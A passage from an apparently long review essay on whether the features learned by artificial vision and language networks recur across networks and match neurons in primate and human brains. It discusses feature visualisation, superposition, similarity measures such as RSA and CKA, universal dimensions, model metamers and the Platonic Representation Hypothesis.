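Feature visualisation may not do this reliably. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which it produced arbitrary pictures unrelated to how the networks processed ordinary photographs. Nobody has tampered with InceptionV1 in this way, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process synthesised images very differently from photographs. A synthesised image may therefore excite a unit without showing why the unit responds to photographs.

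Leavitt and Morcos describe a simpler way for the method to fail, using a 2017 example from Ferenc Huszár. If a neuron responds to random noise, a synthesis method may produce a plain grey square, because grey is the most probable value of every pixel, even though the neuron responds most strongly to images that look like static. These problems matter less for curve detectors, because Olah and colleagues also used photographs, drawings and the weights. They are more serious for someone who compares a feature visualisation with a brain cell and has no other evidence about the unit.

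### Synthesising images for monkeys

Neuroscientists had adopted image synthesis for animal experiments before the mouse study that found fine and coarse textures in V1. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used an artificial network to design images for sites in macaque V4, and drove the recorded activity above the levels that natural images had produced. The same year, Ponce and colleagues showed a monkey images generated by an artificial network, and an algorithm derived new images from those that had most excited a neuron in the inferotemporal cortex. This method largely avoids Olah's worry that the images contain things that excite only the model, because it uses no model of the neuron, although the image generator still limits what can appear.

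These results are compatible with those of Borowski and colleagues, because a synthesised image can excite a neuron more than any photograph does and still give a person a poorer idea of what the neuron responds to.

In a more recent study of V4, *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke and colleagues recorded more than 1,200 neurons. They used a digital twin based on a ResNet-50, an image classifier, to synthesise the image that should excite each neuron most. Many of these images contained textures or shapes, and some looked like eyes. The images also fell into groups that resemble the features of artificial networks, which the researchers see as a sign of "potential shared encoding strategies".

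In 2026 the journal eLife published two reviews of the study. Its overall assessment was that the evidence was "generally solid" but that more controls were needed. Both reviewers worried that the argument was circular because the images might reflect the network rather than the neurons, which is also a concern with the mouse study's digital twin. One asked whether the network was "just re-stating what it already knows". This reviewer suggested looking at the groups in the ResNet before fitting it to any neurons, and repeating the analysis with other designs, such as transformers.

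The researchers showed the synthesised images to the monkeys, and these excited the neurons more than similar photographs did. This is good evidence that the images contain something the neurons respond to. But the test included only 55 neurons, and it did not address whether the groups come from the brain or the network. The predictions also correlated with the recordings at only 0.43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in responses, although some of the rest may be noise that no model could predict. The network's own biases could therefore influence the results so much that the resemblance to artificial features would be likely even if V4 were organised quite differently. Until someone runs the reviewers' controls, the resemblance is very weak evidence for universality.

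### A keynote in Lisbon

Olah, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, made the case for closer cooperation at the 2026 meeting of Cosyne, the conference on computational neuroscience mentioned at the beginning. He asked the organisers not to post the talk online, so the following relies on one attendee's notes and memory, published in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*

Olah told the audience in Lisbon by video that there were "two to three years" in which to influence the effects of AI. Part of his argument was that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand the brain either. The attendee accepted this and asked whether a neuroscientist could understand a chatbot, answering "maybe". The question followed earlier ones about whether a biologist could fix a radio and, from Jonas and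 Kording, whether a neuroscientist could understand a microprocessor.

The attendee thought the talk was not especially well received. The audience applauded a hostile question, and people posted memes about the talk in the conference chat, which someone later said at a dinner were in poor taste. The attendee attributed the reception to a split in the field over the past decade. Many of those who wanted to study intelligent systems of any kind have left for AI research, where there is more money, while those who wanted to understand animals and brains have stayed. On this account, Olah was offering an easier system to people who had mostly chosen the harder one. The attendee said they were more interested in the intelligence of worms.

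## Should one match single neurons, directions or whole populations?

Most of the matches so far pair one unit with one cell. That makes sense if both systems give each feature its own neuron, but there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Goh and colleagues found that nearly a fifth of the CLIP units they sampled responded to several unrelated things, and Fel and colleagues concluded that the separate curve units in InceptionV1 each capture part of one feature. If two systems represent the same features but divide them among neurons differently, comparing single neurons will miss much of the similarity.

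### Several features in one neuron

Superposition lets a layer store more features than it has units. Two units are enough for three features if each feature has its own direction, at 120 degrees to the others:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are the sums that the units compute when that feature is present. A later unit can detect feature 1 by taking the first number and replacing negative values with zero. This gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for either of the others. If features 1 and 2 appear together, their detectors each give only 0.5, so the arrangement works best for features that rarely occur in the same image. Neither unit stands for any one feature. Another network could store the same three features with all the directions turned by 30 degrees. Its units would respond differently, but later layers could extract the same information.

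Neuroscientists have a related idea called mixed selectivity. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues published a well-known example in 2013. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from the frontal lobes of macaques in which many neurons responded to several aspects of a task at once and their tuning shifted with the context.

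Besides saving space, such mixing can help solve some problems. Suppose a monkey should look left for picture A under rule 1 and for picture B under rule 2, and right otherwise. No weighted sum of "picture" neurons and "rule" neurons gives the answer, but a neuron that fires only for picture A under rule 1 helps. If a researcher tested this neuron only under rule 1, it would look like a detector of picture A and might seem to match a unit in an image network.

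A visual neuron can also signal two features by responding to them in opposite ways. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (eLife, 2026) reports recordings from 453 V1 neurons and 394 V4 neurons in macaques. The researchers trained digital twins of these neurons and used them to predict responses to 1.2 million photographs. Many neurons fired steadily when the monkey saw a plain grey screen. One feature raised a neuron's activity above this baseline, a different feature lowered it, and images in between produced intermediate responses. Simulated simple and complex cells did not show this pattern. The evidence is better for V1, where 98 per cent of neurons had a sufficiently accurate twin, than for V4, where 52 per cent did.

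Some visual neurons signal one feature by firing more and another by firing less. Feature visualisation usually looks only for the strongest response, so it would show half of what such a neuron signals. An artificial unit that turns negative sums into zero gives the same output for every image with a negative sum. The neuron's closest counterpart may therefore be a direction, which can have a meaning at each end. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* mentions that DINO, an image network, has directions with opposite meanings at their two ends.

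Recordings from people also suggest that one brain signal can correspond to many units. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* used regression to relate the activity at each electrode channel to the features of an image network. In the fusiform gyrus, a region involved in recognising objects, just over 40 per cent of the visually responsive channels varied with an image's position along some direction in the network's feature space. For one channel, the direction ran from natural to artificial objects. Because the regression chose each direction to fit the brain data, the result shows that the network contains the relevant information, but not that the network itself uses those directions.

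### Are directions easier to interpret than neurons?

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, directly compared single neurons with directions. Starting with an early layer of ResNet50, they grouped images by the activity of all 256 units and took each group's average activity as a direction. They then scored each unit and direction by how similar the five images that most excited it were to one another. A unit whose top five images were two cats and three cars would get a low score.

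Klindt and colleagues used a second image network to measure the similarity. They checked this measure by comparing the network's choices with those of people who had judged which of two images would excite a unit. Agreement reached 0.71 for early layers and was lower for later ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By this rough measure, the directions were easier to interpret than the units. Adding the activity of two units usually made the result less interpretable, but some pairs were easier to interpret together than either unit was alone.

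The group found the same advantage for directions in brain recordings. In data from 449 sites in macaque inferotemporal cortex, the directions picked out faces, keyboard keys and round objects. Directions also did better than single neurons in recordings of 159 neurons from a face area, although the study that first analysed those recordings had emphasised how well individual neurons represent separate properties of a face. In human fMRI data, directions corresponded more closely than single voxels did, both between people and between one person's scanning sessions. The match between people suggests that two brains may share features but divide them differently among their neurons.

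However, directions also did better than units in an untrained network. This isn't very surprising, because each group contains images that produce similar responses across the whole layer, whereas a unit selects images by its own response alone. The grouped images will therefore tend to look more alike even in a random network. In the fMRI data, combining many voxels also cancels some of the noise, which would by itself improve the correspondence between people. Training did change what the directions and units captured, from simple properties such as colour to categories of object. The study gives a good reason to look beyond single neurons, but we can't use the size of the directions' advantage to measure superposition.

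### Are the neurons' own axes special?

A layer's activity can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Randomly rotating the axes replaces each unit with a mixture of units but leaves the distances between points unchanged. If features lie in arbitrary directions, the original units should match another system no better than these mixtures.

Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues developed a test for this. For each neuron in the target system, they find the unit in the source network that correlates with it best on one set of stimuli. They then calculate

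score = average over target neurons j of r(yⱼ, x_m(j)),

where yⱼ is the response of neuron j, x_m(j) is the response of its chosen partner, and r is their correlation on a different set of stimuli. Finally, they rotate the source network's axes and repeat the procedure.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report that the original axes are special in that they are consistent between individual brains, between artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. Their measures also distinguished models of the brain that standard scores barely separated. This is the best general evidence that matching neurons one by one is not a mistake, although some of the biological "neurons" in this line of research are fMRI voxels rather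 than single cells.

A likely cause is the simple function that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a layer's axes "privileged" when something in the design encourages features to line up with them, though features may still not do so. A function such as max(0, z) encourages this because it treats each unit separately. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems that pair units also depend on such a function.

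Language models offer a harder test, because the residual stream, the running total of activity that passes from layer to layer, has no function of this kind. De Varda and colleagues compared the residual streams of twelve language models with that of a small reference model. The average score was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This difference is tiny, but the original axes scored higher in all twelve comparisons. At the start of training the difference was about 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero, and it grew as the models learned. The training algorithm may be one source of the difference, because it adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately. The best rotation they could find scored much higher than the original axes.

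De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical", which reconciles the two lines of evidence. Khosla's group found that real units are better than random directions, and Klindt and colleagues found that other directions can be better still. The original axes are much closer to the best possible ones in vision networks and sensory cortex than in language models. So it is more reasonable to compare a cell with a unit in an image classifier than with a unit in a language model's residual stream.

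### Undoing superposition before comparing

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out how much superposition can lower the score when two systems represent exactly the same features. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and equally strong. If each unit in one network carries a single feature and each unit in the other mixes n features equally, the best correlation between two units is

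1 / √n,

or 0.58 for three features. Two networks can also mix the same number of features in different combinations. If one pairs features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other pairs 2 and 3, 4 and 5, then the best matches correlate at only 0.5. The networks would look half alike although they represent the same things.

To see whether training produces such arrangements, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in each pair started from different random weights and combined their shared features differently. The group then used sparse autoencoders to separate the features again. With 32 units, where both networks had stored nearly all the features, the matching score rose close to 1. With 8 units it fell, probably because the two networks had kept different features, which no method of analysis should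 match.

The results were more mixed with real image networks. In pairs of ResNet50s, the autoencoders raised the score in a deep layer but lowered it in an intermediate one. In pairs of vision transformers, they raised it in both layers tested. Longon and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers contain simpler features with less superposition, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits there. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and nobody knows the true features of these networks.

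Autoencoder features also predicted activity in human visual cortex better than the original units, by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the transformer. The autoencoders were trained without brain data, so their features can't have been adjusted to fit it. The autoencoders may still have created useful new features rather than recovered the network's own, as the group acknowledges.

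Given these results, the lack of a counterpart for a single unit is weaker evidence against universality than it seems, since the feature may be present in another arrangement. But accidental matches are more likely when directions count as candidates, because a layer has a limited number of units but an unlimited number of directions. If the layer has at least as many units as there are images in the experiment, some weighted combination of units will usually reproduce any cell's responses to those images exactly, even if the cell fires at random. A matching direction is therefore convincing only if the researcher obtained it from the network alone, or if it also predicts the cell's responses to new images.

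### Three ways to compare populations

Many researchers skip the search for partners and compare all the recorded neurons with a whole layer. The most direct method is an encoding model. Let X be a table of the network's activity, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let y be one biological neuron's responses to the same images. The researcher chooses the weights β that minimise

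‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²,

where λ penalises large weights. The score is the correlation between the predictions Xβ and the real responses to images left out of the fitting, averaged over neurons. Rotating the network's axes makes no difference, because the regression can undo the rotation. If λ is small, stretching an axis hardly matters either.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how a brain and a network arrange the same images, so no one has to decide which unit corresponds to which cell. For every pair of images, one measures how different the two patterns of activity are, often as 1 minus their correlation. This gives one table of differences for the brain and another for the network, and the score is the correlation between the tables. *Distinct attentional characteristics of neurons with visual feature coding* used RSA to show that V4, two parts of the inferotemporal cortex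 and an image network have similar tables.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related to RSA. If X and Y are the activity tables for the network and the brain, with each column's average subtracted, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. CKA ignores rotations and the overall scale of the activity. Unlike an encoding model, it is sensitive to how strongly a system represents one feature relative to another.

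A small invented example shows how much this matters. Two brain cells respond to four pictures: a large dog, a small dog, a large chair and a small chair. Relative to its average, the first cell responds with 2, 2, −2 and −2, so it signals "animal". The second responds with 1, −1, 1 and −1, so it signals "large", but more weakly. Compare three networks with this brain:

- Network A has the same activity, rotated by 45 degrees, so both its units mix animal and size.
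- Network B has an animal unit (1, 1, −1, −1) and a size unit (2, −2, 2, −2), so it represents size more strongly than the brain does.
- Network C has only the animal unit and doesn't represent size at all.

| Measure | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single unit, averaged over the two cells | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Encoding model | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| RSA | 1 | −0.04 | 0.97 |
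| CKA | 1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoding model has no regularisation penalty and is scored on the same images it was fitted to, and a cell that the network can't predict scores 0. The RSA scores use squared distances because a correlation between patterns of only two numbers is always 1 or −1.

The encoding model ranks network B above network C, while RSA and CKA rank C far above B. Each ranking is correct for what the measure compares. RSA and CKA score network C highly because it reproduces the largest differences in the brain's activity, which are between dogs and chairs. The encoding model scores B higher because B contains both features, regardless of their strength. The encoding model is more useful here for testing whether a feature recurs, since network C lacks one of the two features and still scores 0.97 on RSA and CKA.

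Networks like C may be common in practice. *Representation biases* (2025) argues that networks tend to represent easier features more strongly, so two systems can look highly aligned even if they agree on only some features. A harder feature may be important to the computation but contribute little to the total activity.

The encoding model has the opposite problem, because it gives networks A and B the same score although only B has units like the brain's cells. *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems* (Prince et al., 2024) found this problem in a case study of face and scene selectivity and recommends using few weights, all of them positive. In the example, this rule would lower network A's score, because A can predict the size cell only by subtracting one unit from the other.

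### Can the scores identify a known network?

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, followed the same strategy as Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor. They replaced the brain with an artificial network, recorded from 3,000 units in each layer, and asked which of six candidates resembled it most. The candidates included convolutional networks, a recurrent network and a vision transformer. One candidate always had the same design as the target, usually with different starting weights. There was no noise, so the task was much easier than with a real brain.

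Encoding models identified the right design for most layers but the wrong one for several. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the recurrent network CORnet-S scored best. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might have taken it as evidence of recurrent processing. CKA ranked the correct design first for every target, though some other designs scored nearly as high.

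The choice of images also affected the result. The group measured how clearly a score favours the right answer with

(score of the right design − average score of the others) / (score of the right design + average score of the others).

Photographs and realistic synthetic objects did better than images of texture and noise, even for early layers. The texture and noise set had only 135 images, while the others had about 3,000 each, which may explain part of the difference. Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks networks by how well they predict brain data, has used texture and noise images to test models of V1 and V2.

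In a real study the correct design is unlikely to be among the candidates, so Han and colleagues removed it and tested only whether the scores could identify the target as a convolutional network or a transformer. The scores of the 12 convolutional and 14 transformer candidates overlapped heavily. For the target ResNet34, neither encoding models nor CKA could reliably separate the two groups at six or seven of the layers. The researchers also noted that AlexNet predicted macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

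Convolutional networks and transformers score alike, which makes it hard to infer a brain's architecture from such scores. The implications for universality are less clear. The networks may score alike because they learn similar features, as universality predicts, or because the scores don't capture the differences between them. Deciding between these explanations requires examining the networks' features directly.

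More recent work also shows that a model can predict neural activity accurately without capturing the mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulation of part of a zebrafish's brain, in which the true circuit was known. A search guided by a language model found models that predicted ordinary test data extremely well but failed on new kinds of stimuli. Giving the search information about the circuit's structure helped it recover the mechanism.

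### The dispute over benchmark scores

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticised the use of such scores more broadly in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, published online in 2022. They mainly object that benchmarks measure how well a network predicts responses to a set of images without testing which features produce the predictions. Tigers differ from chairs in both shape and texture, so a brain that relies on shape and a network that relies on texture will both separate them, and their activity may correlate well. To find the difference, an experimenter has to vary shape and texture independently, for example by giving a cat the skin of an elephant. In tests like this, networks trained on ImageNet have often classified the images by texture, while people classify them by shape.

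Bowers and colleagues also argued that networks explain almost none of the findings from psychologists' controlled experiments. They wanted researchers to stop competing for the best predictions and instead build models that account for those findings.

The journal printed the article with replies in 2023. Tal Golan and colleagues answered that neural networks are a language for stating many hypotheses about vision, rather than a single hypothesis, and that researchers can use one network's failure in an experiment to decide what to change in the next. James DiCarlo and colleagues, several of whom work on Brain-Score, complained that the critics offered no better model that can take any image and predict a response. DiCarlo's group proposed adding more comparisons with human behaviour to the shared benchmarks, so that every model is tested on all of them.

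Both replies are good defences of the research programme. A model that explains one visual illusion but can't process a photograph is not an obvious improvement, and a benchmark can include controlled experiments. But neither reply shows that a high score on uncontrolled images is evidence of shared features, which is necessary to argue for universality. The controls that Cao and Yamins cite, such as untrained networks and mismatched brain areas, rule out some trivial explanations, but not the possibility that the score reflects texture rather than shape, because a trained network would beat an untrained one in either case.

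The psychological failures matter less to whether features recur across artificial networks. If every image classifier relied on texture and no human did, texture features would be universal among classifiers but have no counterpart in people.

More demanding tests are beginning to appear. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, start from the direction that an encoding model links to a neuron in inferotemporal cortex and exaggerate the corresponding feature in an image. A model that fits well can still fail this test, because two models can predict the neuron's responses to the same photographs equally well and disagree about what to exaggerate.

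### What each kind of match can support

A match between a unit and a cell supports the most specific prediction, that another network will have a single unit for the same feature. Researchers need this kind of match to reuse labels for individual units. Such a match is more plausible for image networks, whose axes are consistent across networks and with sensory cortex, than for the residual stream of a language model.

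For most purposes, the next network only has to represent the feature somewhere, and a match with a direction can be evidence that it does. For curves, a researcher would take the loop that Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1, fix it before seeing any recordings, and test whether it predicts V4 responses to new curves better than equally complex directions from an untrained network do. If it does, the next step would be to look for the same loop in a transformer rather than for a row of curve units.

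A match between populations supports a claim about the layer as a whole. If many networks predict V4 well, another network with similar training probably will too, and it will probably contain much of the same information. The score doesn't show which features the networks share. Researchers can test whether a particular feature is shared by removing its direction from the layer and measuring how much worse the layer predicts V4.

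## Are the features that brains share the ones that recur across networks?

If a brain counterpart is a sign of generality, features with one should recur in other networks more often than features without one. Studies of single units can't settle this, because researchers mostly picked those units for being interesting. A proper test needs to score each feature in a large, unselected set on both how well it recurs in other networks and how well it matches a brain.

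### Two scores for 200,000 dimensions

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) ran such a test on three sets of trained image networks. The first was 20 copies of ResNet-18 trained on the same task and data from different starting weights. The second was 19 networks of different designs, including transformers, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The third was nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks, such as classifying objects, solving jigsaw puzzles made from images and working out how far an image had been rotated.

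The features were principal components, which are directions in a layer's activity. The first component is the direction along which the layer's responses to a set of images vary most. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Chen and Bonner calculated the components from the layer's responses to 72,128 photographs, after discarding information about where in the image each unit responded. They kept every component, so nobody had selected them for resembling anything.

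They then scored each component on another 872 photographs. To measure universality, they tried to predict the component's value from the activity of every other network in the set. They fitted a weighted sum of the other network's units on some of the photographs and tested it on the rest. The score is

universality(d) = median over the other networks m of r(d, m),

where r(d, m) is the correlation between the predicted and actual values of component d. The brain score uses the same kind of regression, but the predictors are fMRI responses from the visual cortex of eight people who had looked at the same photographs:

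brain similarity(d) = average over people p of r(d, p).

This regression predicts the network's activity from brain activity, the reverse of what an encoding model does. It can therefore give each component its own score, including components that have no counterpart in the brain.

Most components scored close to zero on both measures, and a small minority scored very high on both. Hardly any were easy to predict from the brain but hard to predict from other networks. This last result matters most here, because a brain match for such a component would mislead a researcher about other networks.

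| Networks in the set | Components | Correlation between the two scores | Correlation allowing for order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Different designs | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Untrained | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The last column shows the correlation after controlling for a component's place in the list. Early components capture the largest differences between images, which are easier to predict from almost anything. This alone would produce some correlation between the scores, and it seems to account for roughly half of the correlation in the trained networks. The remaining correlation is statistically significant, and Chen and Bonner found the same pattern at every depth of the networks and in each of the eight people.

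In their 2024 preprint of the same title, Chen and Bonner tested whether two scores from the same kind of regression are bound to agree. They simulated 20 artificial "networks" and 20 artificial "people", and gave all the people but only one of the networks the same underlying signals. The method correctly found components that were similar to the brain but not universal across networks. When they replaced the weighted sums with the single best-matching predictor, all the scores fell, but the components stayed in much the same order.

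### The untrained networks

The strongest correlation in the table is for untrained networks. This is because a rank correlation measures how consistently one score rises with the other, not how much it rises. In untrained networks, brain similarity rose slowly with universality and stayed low even for the most universal components, whereas in trained networks it rose sharply among the most universal components.

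The most and least universal components also captured different things. Chen and Bonner found that the 100 most universal components in the second-to-last layer of the ResNet-50s grouped images of people, sports, animals and food. These groupings had a correlation of 0.37 with the similarity of the images' written captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal components. The universal components of untrained networks mostly reflected broad gradients of brightness, and their correlation with the captions was 0.05.

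As with number units, photographs and random filters are enough to produce features that many networks share and that brain activity predicts to some extent. The evidence of learning is that trained networks reach much higher brain scores, with components that depend on what an image shows, rather than that the scores are correlated.

### Choosing stimuli on which networks agree

In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024) developed a method for finding sentences that several language models represent similarly and sentences that they represent differently, and did the same with images and vision models. In both language and vision, the models' activity matched brain responses better for the stimuli that the models represented similarly. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that networks resemble brains because both have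 converged on the same representations.

Choosing the stimuli this way brings the study closer to an experiment than a correlation across existing features can be. But the sentences on which the models disagree probably differ from the others in other ways too. If they are stranger or more ambiguous, for example, people's brains may also respond to them less consistently, and any model would then predict the responses worse. Hosseini and colleagues did examine which properties distinguish the two kinds of stimuli, which is the right way to look for such explanations. Their result concerns whole sentences and images, though, so it doesn't identify the features that the models and the brain share.

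A post on the forum LessWrong, *universal dimensions of visual representation*, called Chen and Bonner's study "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is the idea that very different learners will settle on the same concepts because of how the world is organised. Whether that assessment of the study is right depends on what the shared dimensions are.

### Are the shared dimensions just the coarse ones?

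Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its ten most universal components, and then to five, and compared it with the brain again using RSA. The scores barely fell, and for the trained networks they rose slightly. This does not prove that these few dimensions make up everything that networks and brains have in common.

However, RSA mainly registers the largest differences in activity, as the invented example of dogs and chairs showed, and the universal components tend to be the large, early ones. A network could lose many finer features it shares with the brain with little effect on its score, so the result partly reflects how RSA measures similarity. Size doesn't fully explain universality either, since some of the first ten components were no more universal than components much further down the list.

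A later study separates size from universality more cleanly. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, examined 162 networks, using the second-to-last layer of each and 22,248 photographs of objects. Bonner is one of the authors, but the method is different. For each network, the group made a table S of how similar it treats every pair of photographs as being, and then looked for a smaller table W with no negative entries such that

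S ≈ W Wᵀ.

Each of W's 50 columns is a dimension, such as "food", that applies to some photographs more than others. For every pair of networks, the group matched the dimensions one to one. They then scored each dimension by its average agreement with its matches, minus the agreement expected by chance.

Universality scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Two runs of the analysis on the same network agreed at about 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only about two-thirds of the achievable score. People who looked at the photographs for a sample of the dimensions could not interpret 78 per cent of the least universal ones, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. They judged most of the universal ones to be at least partly about meaning.

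Mahner and colleagues also removed each dimension in turn to see how much the network's table of similarities depended on it. A dimension's universality was barely correlated with its importance (0.08), so in this analysis the universal dimensions weren't simply the most important ones. When the group split each network's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half, the more universal half better predicted recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques. It also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (42 per cent correct against 37, where guessing gives 33).

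Evidence from brains alone also counts against the idea that only large dimensions are shared. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that different people's brains share dimensions whose sizes span almost four orders of magnitude, once the researchers have aligned the responses. But people have the same visual anatomy, so artificial networks may still lack small dimensions that two brains share.

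The universal dimensions may be coarse in another sense, because they represent broad categories such as animals, food and household objects. Few people would doubt that the next good image classifier will separate animals from furniture. The studies are much less informative about features that take an interpretability researcher weeks to describe, such as a unit that detects curves in one orientation. Neither study is well suited to finding such features, because Chen and Bonner's method discards position and Mahner and colleagues looked only near the output.

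### Features that belong to one network

Both studies found that most dimensions are not widely shared. A session at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN 2025) covered whether the unshared ones are "necessarily misaligned with the brain". The odd-one-out test suggests that they aren't entirely misaligned, since even the less universal half of a network's dimensions did better than guessing.

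Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, showed how much of the way a network responds to images can be unique to that network. Metamers are physically different stimuli to which a system responds identically. To make one, they recorded a network's activity at some stage while it processed a photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Every later stage then has nearly the same activity too, so the network gives the two images the same label. They discarded any attempt in which the labels differed or the match was no better than between random pairs of images.

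People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could usually recognise metamers made from early stages, but their performance fell towards chance for the last stages of all ten standard vision networks. Many of these images looked like noise. Performance also fell in this way for two networks trained to recognise spoken words. Changes to the training or design made metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as ordinary photographs.

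When Feather and colleagues ran the first experiment, three of the five networks they tested ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, which is the usual measure of how well a network models the brain. A network can therefore predict the brain's responses to photographs very well and still treat two images as identical when a person would never confuse them.

One further result, however, supports a link between brains and universality. People could usually recognise a network's metamers if other networks could, and failed if other networks failed. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores its own particular set of differences between images, in addition to those the task requires it to ignore. What a network doesn't share with people, it mostly doesn't share with other networks either. Chen and Bonner found the same relationship from the opposite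 direction.

Single units can be private even when two networks differ in nothing but their random starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on the same text. They recorded every unit's activity over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found its most similar unit in each of the other copies. To see what would count as similar by chance, they repeated the search with random mixtures of the other copy's units. For unit i,

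excess(i) = average over the other copies of (best correlation with a unit − best correlation with a mixture).

Gurnee and colleagues called a unit universal if its excess was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units qualified, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and 4.2 per cent in the small GPT-2. They admit that the threshold is arbitrary, but few units would pass at any similar threshold.

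The universal units were usually silent and occasionally very active, as a unit that detects one specific thing would be. Many had a clear meaning. For example, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical texts. The activity of most other units followed a bell curve, as one would expect from a mixture of many influences.

These figures are a rough upper limit on the share of universal single units in language models that differ in more than their starting weights. The share of universal directions could be much higher.

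### Do large models converge on one representation?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between vision and language networks, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. If the brain has such a model too, any feature it shares with one capable network should also appear in other capable networks.

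Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models using captioned photographs. For each photograph, they listed the ten others that the vision network treated as most similar and the ten captions that the language model treated as most similar to that photograph's caption. They then counted how many of the ten photographs had their captions on the second list. They found that this overlap grows as the language models improve. Other measures, such as CKA, gave the same trend.

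Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of the trend comes from the size of the networks. Suppose that two layers of d units each respond completely at random to n images. Their average CKA is not zero but about

d / (d + n),

which is 0.5 for 1,024 units and 1,024 images. Real units are correlated, which changes the exact value, but wider layers still tend to score higher for no good reason. Deeper networks have a further advantage, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and a deeper network offers more pairs. The overlap of nearest neighbours is much less affected by width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 images, chance gives an overlap of 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, however wide the layers are.

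To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the photographs, repeated the whole analysis many times, and took the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceeded. Calling this threshold τ, the corrected score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0),

where s is the original score. They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the ability of the language model, and afterwards at 0.45. For the overlap of neighbours the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agree about which images are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

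The stronger claim is still disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction may have removed the trend in CKA, because Gröger and colleagues applied it to the maximum over all pairs of layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ both in what they compare and in whether they use near neighbours or all pairs, so it isn't clear which difference explains the result. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no agreement on what the networks are converging to.

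*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with only 0.612 for trained models. On that measure, training makes the models less alike, and much of their similarity comes from having the same architecture. The inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe might explain some of the untrained models' high score, but the result is still a good reason to distrust uncorrected scores as evidence of a shared model of reality.

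*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also emphasises that agreement applies only to the inputs that someone has compared. For example, networks that agree closely on photographs can disagree completely about a metamer that looks like noise.

Even if the weaker hypothesis is right, we can infer little from it about which particular features networks share. Two networks could both place a photograph of a poodle among other poodles, one because of the curly coat and the other because of the shape of the head. The photograph would have the same neighbours in both networks, even though they used different features.

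### Can a brain match predict a particular feature?

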